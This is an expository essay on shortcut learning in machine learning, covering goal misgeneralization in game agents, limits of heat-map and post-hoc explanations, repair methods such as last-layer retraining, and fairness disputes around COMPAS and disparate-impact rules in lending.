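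Either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall, could explain this behaviour. When the researchers made the wall passable, the program went through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same training.

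A crude score could make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the program got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a policy that moves and jumps to the right at random. Their method raised the figure to 71.7%, using unrewarded practice on the new levels and one human choice between two possible goals. They work for or with the company that owns the method, so an independent test would be useful.

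It isn't always obvious which behaviour is wrong. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a failure only if someone wanted it to find lines.

The coin failure is easy to reduce if the developer knows about it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original finding and reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found the problem in simple grid worlds when developers used the standard method of training programs on randomly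 varied levels. The problem was less severe under a method that looks for levels where the program falls furthest short of what it could have achieved.

### Does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Researchers went looking for these failures, and in HANS and the coin experiment they designed the new conditions to produce them. Comparisons of many models on less contrived changes indicate that test scores are more useful outside the original data than these cases might suggest.

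*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared large numbers of models on familiar data and on shifted versions of the same tasks, such as recognising objects, satellite scenes and wild animals. On many of these tasks, the models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the shifted data, and their scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a suitable scale. Exceptions included some artificial distortions of photographs and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

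This is good evidence that improving a model's test score usually adds some accuracy elsewhere. It fits Nastl and Hardt's work on tabular data, where models that used every input stayed ahead on new groups. But it concerns the models' ranking rather than their accuracy. Every model on the line may do much worse on the new data, and a hospital with one model needs to know how often that model will be right.

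An average can also hide cases where the ranking of two models reverses. Suppose one model relies moderately on a cue and another heavily. The cue misleads in 2% of test cases but a larger share of cases in use.

| Accuracy | Moderate reliance | Heavy reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the cue works | 80% | 90% |
| Cases where the cue misleads | 60% | 40% |
| Test, cue misleads in 2% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
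| New data, cue misleads in 20% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| New data, cue misleads in 50% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

When the cue misleads in 20% of new cases, the second model is still more accurate on average, so a plot of average scores would show that test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere. But the second model is 20 points less accurate than the first for the people in that 20%. Its average falls below the first model's only when the cue misleads in more than a third of cases.

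Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in widely used benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025), they searched the shifted data for subsets where a higher test score went with *lower* accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the shifted cases. A search like this will turn up some subsets by luck, so the result is most convincing where the cases in a subset have something recognisable in common, as they report. The result is consistent with the finding of Miller and colleagues, which was about averages, but it shows that a good average is weak evidence that shortcuts are doing no harm.

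MNLI scores only partly predicted how the four models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested would do on the HANS pairs where the rules fail. BERT had the highest MNLI score and also did best on those pairs, with an average of 12%. But the model with the lowest MNLI score, 67%, came second with 6%. The other two scored 72% and 77% on MNLI and only 1 or 2% on those pairs.

The dispute therefore seems to be largely about what people want to learn from the test. The test score is a reasonable guide for choosing among models that will be used on a broad mixture of cases, but a poor guide to how a model will perform on a particular kind of patient, or when the cue stops working for everyone at once.

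### Conditions for a later failure

We can work out from the same example when a model that passes its test will go on to fail. Let *a* be its accuracy where the cue works and *b* its accuracy where the cue misleads. Let *r* be the share of misleading cases in the test and *q* their share in use. The test score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, and the score in use is the same with *q* in place of *r*. Subtracting one from the other gives

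fall in accuracy = (*q* − *r*) × (*a* − *b*)

When the cue comes to mislead in half of cases, the formula gives 0.48 × 50 = 24 points for the model that relies heavily on the cue and 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points for the other model. This assumes that nothing else about the cases changes.

**Accuracy falls only if the cue's link with the answer changes.** If *q* equals *r*, accuracy stays the same however bad the model's reasons are. The link between the look of an X-ray and the rate of pneumonia did not hold in Indiana, and the researchers broke the link between the right-hand wall and the coin. A decision can also break a link, as sending asthmatics home would have done. The second factor in the formula matters as much as the first, because a changed link barely lowers the accuracy of a model that hardly relies on the cue.

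**The affected cases have to be rare in the test.** Otherwise the low value of *b* would pull down the test score and somebody would probably notice. In MNLI, the 261 training pairs that contradict the word rule make up 0.07% of the data. If a test of 10,000 pairs has the same mix, a model that gets all such pairs wrong will lose about seven answers. That loss is smaller than the standard error of the score, which is about 37 answers at 84% accuracy.

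Rarity in training helps create the fault, because a model gains little by learning to handle cases it almost never sees. There is no general threshold for how common these cases must be to prevent it. Exceptions in 2% of levels substantially changed the game program's behaviour, but a model might need many more examples to learn a harder alternative to the shortcut.

**Nobody measures the right outcome after deployment.** This lets a model's mistakes continue, although it doesn't cause the first ones. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Based on the test, the model should catch 95 of them, but in use it catches 60. If doctors follow up only the patients it flags, the 40 it misses are recorded as healthy. Anyone who checks the model against those records will find that it caught all 60 known cases.

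To find the other 40, the hospital would have to examine some patients the model had cleared, or find out later who came back ill. Measuring the wrong thing can also hide a failure. A developer who recorded how often the game program reached the end of a level would have seen excellent results even if it never picked up the coin.

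## Whether transparency reveals wrong reasons, and what repair costs

Looking inside a model might expose a shortcut that a good test score hides. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule this way, and much of the case for transparency depends on whether other people can do the same. The team's model consisted of rules it could read, and it had doctors to ask about them. Someone with only a post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot read the model itself, and even someone who can may not recognise a fault.

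### Heat maps and the horse photographs

Heat maps are a common way to explain an image network's answer. They colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 10 for "horse", and two units in the layer before the output contributed 8 and 2 points. The method credits the units with those amounts, then divides each unit's credit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose credits still add up to 10. If 7 of the 10 points land on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, the network is mostly recognising the tag.

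A network that relies on a shortcut can still produce a sensible-looking map, because not every picture contains the shortcut. If a classifier identifies horses by a copyright tag, its map for a photograph without the tag may highlight the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found such a classifier by looking for patterns across whole collections of maps. Their software draws a map for every picture, scores how similar each pair of maps is, and groups the similar ones. A person then looks at some maps from each group and decides whether they show a good reason for the answer.

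Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method on shortcuts they already knew about. They made nine datasets from five image collections, using four of the collections in two versions. The shortcuts were the brightness of the background behind a square, a bold watermark on photographs of smiling people, sex in a test for blond hair, the different tints of tissue samples from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. Except in the follicle data, each dataset had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups, where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, had only ten.

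The clustering gave consistently accurate groups only for the squares. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task, the researchers never got a usable set of groups. In one version of the smiling task, the clustering marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on a plot of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut in advance could have done the same.

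These were hard conditions, since ten images may be too few to form a recognisable group. The clustering also found patterns that nobody had planted. It separated a few tissue images with a black bar across them, all showing healthy tissue, and it sorted portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these patterns as distractions from the intended shortcuts, but they may have been real shortcuts too, which the researchers could not check without labels.

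Searching through heat maps can reveal unexpected problems, but finding none is weak evidence that the network is sound. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) likewise found that post-hoc explanations can miss shortcuts that nobody suspected.

Heat maps also can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine cue when both occupy the same pixels. A hospital's tint, for example, covers the whole tissue sample, including the cells. A map that highlights the cells would look reassuring to a pathologist, but the network might be responding to their colour rather than their shape.

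### How much an explanation leaves out

Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can match a black box everywhere. If one did, it would compute the same thing, and the user wouldn't need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases must misdescribe it on the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are. This matters for shortcuts because they fail on unusual cases. Only 0.07% of the sentence pairs in MNLI contradicted the word rule, so an explanation could agree with a model on 99.9% of pairs and still be wrong about every pair that did.

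An explanation of a black box can leave out how its inputs interact, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model subtracts 20 points from the risk score of asthmatics over 65 and changes no one else's score. Half of the patients are over 65, a tenth have asthma, and the two are unrelated. An analyst explains the model with one curve per input, each showing that input's average effect. Adding up the curves gives a reduction of 11 points for an older asthmatic and 9 points for a younger one, when the true figures are 20 and zero. A doctor reading the explanation would usefully learn that the model lowers scores for asthma, but would get the wrong idea of which patients are affected.

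Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much such curves convey. They trained four kinds of black-box model, including random forests and neural networks, on 13 real tabular datasets. For each explanation method, they read off every input's effect, added the effects and used the total as a prediction. They did not adjust the curves to fit the data better, so the result depends on the explanation rather than on further training.

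The best method was SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs so that the shares add up to the black box's output. When the researchers averaged these shares into curves, the curves accounted for 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions on new cases. The figure for LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, was 54%. Shuffling the values within each curve made the predictions worse than always guessing the average, so the scores depended on what the explanations contained.

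Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well the curves predicted the real outcomes in the classification datasets. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data and 0.895 for the SHAP curves. They take this as an argument for keeping the black box, because the user gets its extra accuracy and an explanation that conveys nearly as much about the task as the additive model would.

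The accuracy gap is large enough to matter, since 0.917 means about 17% fewer wrongly ranked pairs than 0.900. However, the additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, and a model with such terms, like the one in the 2015 pneumonia study, might have closed part of the gap.

The second half of the argument is weaker, because a model can predict the outcome well without describing the black box well. A plain linear model, which explains nothing about the black boxes, had an AUC of 0.883, higher than the curves from two of the four explanation methods. The SHAP curves missed a fifth of the variation, including the effects of inputs acting together, as in the asthma example, and that missing part could contain a fault. The additive model's curves show its whole prediction.

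Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure does not show whether people can understand an explanation. They also say it cannot settle questions such as whether someone can contest a decision. They did not plant any shortcuts, so the study does not show how often an explanation would reveal one.

The study shows that some popular ways of grading explanations are unreliable. The researchers deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures scored the intact versions higher. Two measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on a few inputs did so only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Three others, including the researchers' own, did so at least 95% of the time. An analyst who picks the explanation that looks simplest may therefore pick a worse one.

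### Readable models and their readers

An interpretable model removes the fidelity problem, but somebody still has to notice when something is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that giving people an interpretable model did not help them notice its mistakes.

This result is evidence against the idea that a doctor or loan officer will catch a readable model's errors just because its workings are on the screen. It is weaker evidence against careful inspection before anyone uses the model, because spotting a wrong prediction requires some idea of the right answer for that case, whereas the pneumonia team's doctors only had to judge whether a general rule made medical sense.

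The asthma rule was also unusually easy to question, because it contradicted something every doctor knows. Suppose a model adds risk whenever a patient's X-ray came from a portable machine. A doctor would probably approve, since the sickest patients can't walk to the X-ray department. But the model would overestimate risk at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. The doctor could see exactly how many points a portable X-ray adds, but would need to know how hospitals differ to recognise the shortcut.

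The pneumonia findings are case histories, so we can't infer from them how often inspection works. The doctors who questioned asthma and chest pain may have accepted other, equally misleading patterns. A readable model guarantees only that the people inspecting it can see such patterns.

### Tests that need no transparency

People can also look for shortcuts without understanding how the model works, by testing it under different conditions, as Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans.

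The most direct way to check whether a model is right for the wrong reasons is to test it on data from another site, as Zech and colleagues did with the Indiana X-rays. This can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, but collecting the data takes time and money, and some shortcuts also work at the new site, so the test won't detect them.

Testers who suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can score it separately on the cases where that cue misleads. One of Delzer and Bender's networks learned to detect breast cancer from tissue samples in which nearly all the cancerous ones came from one hospital and nearly all the healthy ones from another. It was right on 99.0% of the validation images, which are held back from training and used to choose between versions of a model. On a test with equal numbers of images from every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it was right on 55.3%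 overall and 9.2% for the worst combination.

Subgroup scores are reliable only if each group has enough cases. Each mismatched group had only two validation images. The network got both wrong in one group and both right in the other, so a tester would have thought it had a problem with only one group. In the balanced test, it was right on only about one in ten images in each mismatched group, assuming it stayed close to 100% on the two matched groups. The scores also have to come from images outside the training set. This network was right on every training image in every group because it had memorised the few exceptions.

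A third option is to change the suspected cue and leave the rest of the input alone. Researchers often do this with Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling waterbirds from land birds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. In 95% of the training images (all but 240 of 4,795), waterbirds have water behind them and land birds have land.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of this benchmark, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst.

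| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The birds are the same in both columns, so the backgrounds must cause the difference. Even the network trained without any mismatched images could recognise the birds once the backgrounds were removed.

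Removing a cue can itself bias a network's prediction. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut. If the top half is blacked out, a network may treat the empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Swapping one cue for another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays, avoids this problem.

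These tests give firmer evidence than a heat map because they measure what the model does when conditions change. But except for trying new data, they require someone to suspect the cue first. This suggests a more modest use for explanations, which is to help find cues to test. If a heat map highlights a watermark, a tester can move the watermark and see whether the model's output changes. The map can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the test will rule out false alarms.

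### Three ways to repair a network

Once people have found a shortcut, they may be able to remove it. In an additive model this can take a single edit, as with the asthma term. A neural network has no separate term to edit, so repairing it usually takes more training and extra information about the shortcut.

One approach is to penalise the network for using it. In the method of Ross and colleagues (2017), a person marks the parts of each training picture that should not matter, such as the corner with the watermark. The computer then trains the network to minimise

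prediction error + λ × influence of the marked parts

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the computer works out how much the marked parts contribute to the answer and adjusts the weights to reduce both terms. With a large enough λ, the network will accept more errors on the training pictures in return for ignoring the watermark.

This only works if someone can outline the shortcut in the picture, which is impossible for a tint. A newer version takes pictures from a single class and averages the network's internal representations separately for those with the cue and those without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the cue, and the method penalizes any sensitivity in that direction.

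Another approach is to minimise the error on the worst-performing group. The developer divides the training cases by both the right answer and the cue, which gives four groups for Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the largest groups have the most influence. This method instead gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's error is high, so a group of 56 images can count as much as one of 3,498. A large network may memorise the 56 images, so developers also limit how closely it can fit the training data.

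The last approach leaves most of the network alone. The final layer of an image classifier takes a list of features that the earlier layers have computed, gives each a weight and adds them up. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the earlier layers had learned to represent both the bird and the background, and that the final layer put too much weight on the background. Their repair has three steps:

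1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Take a separate set of images and keep equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
3. Discard the final layer and train a new one on the balanced images, leaving the other layers unchanged.

The third step amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so it is quick. The table compares ordinary training with the last two repairs on Waterbirds and three other tasks. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

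| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Training for the worst group | New final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, background | 98.1% / 74.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| Blond hair, sex | 95.3% / 46.9% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
| Sentence inference, words such as "not" | 82.8% / 65.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
| Toxic comments, group mentioned | 92.1% / 55.6% | 88.9% / 69.9% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

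Both repairs raised accuracy on the worst group in every task, by between 9 and 42 percentage points, and lowered average accuracy by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. Training a new final layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network, which supports the idea that the earlier layers had already learned the genuine cue. But when Kirichenko and colleagues paired a very easy shortcut with a hard genuine cue (the difference between cars and trucks) and made the shortcut perfectly reliable in training, a new final layer recovered the genuine cue much less well.

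### Repair with very little data

These benchmarks supply hundreds of exceptions or a separate set of labelled images. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when a developer has almost none. In eight of their nine datasets, the smallest group had eight training images. They also included two methods based on the direction that represents the cue. One removes that direction from the network's internal representation, and the other is the newer penalty described above.

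The fifth method creates new training images. Software alters a picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then says whether the right answer has changed too. If the software has only made the watermark bolder, the right answer is the same, so the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label, as a new example for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Averaging their published results over the nine datasets gives these figures. The group average counts every group equally, however few images it has.

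| Method | Group average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 65% | 22% |
| New final layer | 69% | 36% |
| Training for the worst group | 71% | 48% |
| Removing the cue's direction | 75% | 48% |
| Penalising the cue's direction | 79% | 61% |
| New images, checked by a teacher | 84% | 63% |

Retraining the final layer helped much less here than on Waterbirds. Most of the datasets provided only 32 balanced images for retraining, all taken from the training set. The network had usually memorised these images and made no mistakes on them, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On the follicle dataset, which provided 372 images, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%, the best result of any method there.

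The last method in the table ranks well for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Bender helped to invent it, and the teacher in these experiments was another network that the researchers had trained on balanced data. A hospital with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use that network instead of repairing the faulty one. A human expert could be the teacher instead, but would have to judge thousands of altered pictures. The method also failed on one version of the tissue data, where it left average accuracy across groups unchanged and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%. The researchers could not work out why.

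All the other methods in the table need labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used labels from the heat-map clusters instead of the true ones, the repairs usually worked less well. On the follicle data, the penalty method raised the group average from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the clusters' labels. A mistaken explanation can therefore do harm even after people have correctly guessed that a shortcut exists.

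Choosing among the repaired networks was also difficult. The researchers tried many settings and kept whichever did best on the validation images, but the smallest groups had only two images, so a bad network could score best by luck.

### Why the headline score can fall

In the Waterbirds results, a new final layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average weights images whose background doesn't match the bird at 5%, their share of the training data. In the other 95%, the background points to the right answer, so it helps with birds that are small, blurred or hard to identify. A network that ignores the background loses this help on 95% of the images and does better on the other 5%.

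We can estimate when the repair is worth it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each network is equally accurate on both mismatched groups. The published figures then imply the following:

| Share of mismatched images | Ordinary network | New final layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, as in training | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| 22% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 87.1% | 93.6% |

The repaired network is more accurate on average than the ordinary one once about 22% of the images are mismatched. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the ordinary network may do better on one mismatched group than on the other. Below that point, the repair lowers average accuracy and mainly improves results for birds in unusual places. If the backgrounds will always match as often as they did in training, someone who only wants to count birds should keep the ordinary network.

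The repaired network's score is also much steadier, changing by less than one percentage point across the table while the ordinary network's falls by 11. A developer who doesn't know where people will use the network can more reliably promise how well the repaired one will perform, even though its headline score is lower.

A fall in average accuracy does not prove that a repair has worked, however. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the same method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which also show a patch. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for malignant ones but dropped significantly for benign ones, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The network may have started to call more patch-free lesions malignant, which would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms without making the network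 any better at telling the two apart. The researchers question whether the method removes every unwanted feature from the network's predictions. To find out, a tester could add patches to some of the photographs, remove them from others, and see whether the diagnoses change.

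## Fairness and the duty to give reasons

When a model relies on a shortcut, its errors often fall mostly on one group, such as the people whose hair colour a network got wrong because of their sex. When those errors affect defendants or loan applicants, the unevenness is also unfair. People who favour readable models often argue that these models are fairer, so that giving up some accuracy brings more equal treatment. The most disputed example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole.

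### COMPAS and the three-rule list

COMPAS estimates the risk that someone will be arrested again after release. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret, and the score takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with the three-rule list from CORELS, which comes from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules apply in order:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
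2. For anyone else aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. For anyone else with more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. For everyone who remains, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS. Each is right in roughly two cases out of three, so on these data COMPAS's secrecy and extra inputs did not make it more accurate.

That reveals little about fairness. Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. Police later arrest 50 people in each group.

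| | False alarms, A | Missed arrests, A | False alarms, B | Missed arrests, B | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70% |
| Model 2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 70% |

The two models are equally accurate, even within each group. But Model 2 wrongly flags half of the people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble, and only a tenth of those in group B.

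Reporters at ProPublica found this kind of difference in COMPAS in 2016. Among Broward County defendants with no new arrest in two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of re-arrest in both groups. Both claims can be true. Let *p* be the share of a group that police arrest again, *t* the share of those people whom the model flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who are arrested again. Then

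false alarm rate = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Suppose *t* and *v* are both 60% in two groups. The false alarm rate is then 40% in the first group, where *p* is 50%, and 27% in the second, where *p* is 40%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a larger share of harmless people are flagged in the first.

The same arithmetic applies to the three rules. They don't use race, but Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all of her datasets, so the rules' mistakes could also affect racial groups unequally. Anyone who wants to dispute the rules can at least see that they treat young men differently from young women, and that they predict an arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record. A judge can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

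### Whether the score depended on race

ProPublica also claimed that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants of similar age and record. Its reporters couldn't see the formula, so they fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as an input, and concluded from the weight on race that the scores depended on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because a model can closely imitate a score while using different inputs.

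An extreme example shows how. Imagine a secret score that depends only on age and gives 6 points at age 20 and 2 points at ages 40 and 60. In one group, half the people are 20 and half are 60. In the other, everyone is 40. An analyst who fits a straight line for age, plus a fixed amount for the first group, will get

score = 6 − 0.1 × age + 2 (first group only)

This formula reproduces every score exactly but gives the wrong reasons for them. The group term compensates for fitting a straight line to the effect of age, which is not linear. Rudin thinks COMPAS is probably not linear either, so it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

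Her objection doesn't affect the difference in false alarms, which ProPublica found by counting outcomes. She also can't show that COMPAS ignores race, since she can't see the formula. Nobody would need to infer whether the three-rule list uses race, and people could instead debate whether prior offences are a fair input when some neighbourhoods have more police than others.

### Looking for a fairer model

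When many models are about equally accurate, some may treat groups more equally than others. Rudin and colleagues propose listing all the good models of a readable kind, scoring each for fairness and keeping the fairest. For the COMPAS data, a program listed 1,365 small decision trees, few enough for a computer to check in one pass. The developer should then test the chosen tree on new data, because the best fairness score among 1,365 trees will be partly due to chance.

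The gain depends on how much the good models differ, and sometimes they all have the same fault. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of cases. One was a plan in Johnson County, Kansas, to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Every model they tried before making adjustments had a significant racial disparity, so choosing among them would not have been enough to remove it.

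They chose a separate cut-off for each group instead. They measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need the programme would reach, and accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who turn out to need help. Lowering a group's cut-off never reduces its recall, so for a fixed number of places there is one set of cut-offs that equalises recall. The researchers set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

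| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | Richer and poorer areas |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 | Over-age pupils and others |
| School crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 | Richer and poorer schools |

Before the adjustment, recall in the Kansas programme was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in the school dropout programme reached 250%. The new cut-offs greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). That alone would be weak evidence that precision was unaffected, since each programme had only five to ten test periods, but the changes were also small.

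One likely reason is that people near the two cut-offs have similar needs. Suppose the Kansas programme takes 40 places from one group and gives them to another. If 52% of the people who lose a place would have gone back to jail, and 50% of those who gain one, the programme makes 0.8 fewer correct choices out of 500, and precision falls by 0.16 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of precision where places are plentiful, or where the inputs are much less predictive for one group. Their results were less steady for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data.

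This is good evidence that such programmes can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy, but it isn't an argument for readable models, because separate cut-offs work on a random forest as well as on a logistic regression. The cut-offs also require the user to know each person's group and to treat the groups differently, which a lender generally can't lawfully do by race.

The term in American law for the fairer model is a "less discriminatory alternative". Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages one group more than others. Even if the policy serves a business need, a challenger can win by showing that an alternative would meet that need with less disparity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to search for a fairer model because equally accurate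 models often exist. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas are more cautious in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They find only weak limits on a company's ability to search, but point out that nobody can properly compare two models without held-out data.

Lenders now have less reason to search. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the regulation now states that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, although it still forbids lenders from intentionally using neutral criteria as proxies for characteristics such as race. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Written arguments in the first lawsuit against it will continue until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging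 CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). On 29 October, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

States can still make their own rules, and New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports the industry's complaint that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The complaint has more force against measures like separate cut-offs by race than against a search among models that don't use race, since such a search uses race only to compare the models' results.

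### When a simpler rule is less fair

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a model can make it both less accurate and less fair. It considers an institution that ranks applicants and admits them from the top. An applicant's true value to the institution depends on a set of features, but not on whether the applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, but the disadvantaged group's share of applicants falls as the value rises.

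A simple rule, in their sense, uses only some of the applicants' features. It puts applicants who match on those features into one box and assigns each of them the box's average value. At least one box must contain applicants of different value, and the averages must not coincide by accident. Efficiency is the average value of the people admitted, and equity is the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

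Under these assumptions, they prove that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every number of places, and better in both respects at some number. They also prove that adding group membership to a rule that ignores it and lumps different applicants together makes the rule more efficient and less equitable.

A hypothetical college with 200 applicants illustrates both results. The applicants all have the same grades, and 100 come from each group. An applicant with a strong essay has a value of 80, and one with a weak essay has a value of 40. In the advantaged group 60 applicants have strong essays, and in the disadvantaged group 30 do. To simplify its decisions, the college stops reading essays. Every applicant then has the same predicted value of 58, and the college fills 30 places by lottery.

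| Rule | Average value of those admitted | Disadvantaged applicants admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore essays and group | 58 | 15 |
| Ignore essays, use group | 64 | 0 |
| Read essays, ignore group | 80 | 10 |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then hold a lottery | 80 | 30 |

(The first and third rows are averages over many lotteries.)

The last rule is better than the first on both counts. The general proof uses the same move, which is either to take a strong disadvantaged applicant out of a box and rank that person higher, or to take out a weak advantaged applicant and rank that person lower. Most of the work is showing that such a move is always available.

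The second row shows the incentive to use group membership. Without the essays, an advantaged applicant has an expected value of 64 and a disadvantaged one 52, so a college that cares only about the average will want to know each applicant's group. If it reads the essays, it gains nothing from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see something similar in a field experiment by Agan and Starr. When some American employers could no longer ask applicants about criminal records, the racial gap in callbacks grew, perhaps because employers were using race to guess who had a record.

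But the third row is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem against readable models. If the college reads the essays but ignores group, the average value rises from 58 to 80 and the number of disadvantaged students falls from 15 to 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example, but reply that it is still misleading to think simple rules are fairer, because a third rule beats the simple one on both counts. In the college's case, that rule has to use group to choose between applicants with equally strong essays. If the law forbids this, the theorem doesn't give the college a better rule it can use, and a more accurate model may admit fewer disadvantaged students.

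The theorem also applies more clearly to some readable models than to others. A short decision tree gives many different people the same score, as the three-rule list does. An additive model that keeps every input may give nearly everyone a different score, so it may not count as simple in the theorem's sense. A black box that lacks an important input also gives different people the same score, and its owner has the same incentive to use group membership.

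So a readable model makes some kinds of unfairness easier to see and argue about, but readability alone doesn't make it fairer. Someone still has to count the mistakes it makes in each group.

### Correcting a mistake

Transparency also benefits the person affected by a decision more directly. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS inputs sometimes determine bail decisions. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. Most of those errors probably won't change the decision, but a defendant who doesn't know which inputs matter can't tell which errors are worth contesting.

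The three rules make this easy. A 22-year-old man with one prior offence should get a prediction of no arrest. If his file wrongly lists two offences, the second rule predicts an arrest, and he can show that correcting the file reverses the prediction. He can also accept the facts and challenge the rule, for instance by arguing that a court shouldn't hold his age against him.

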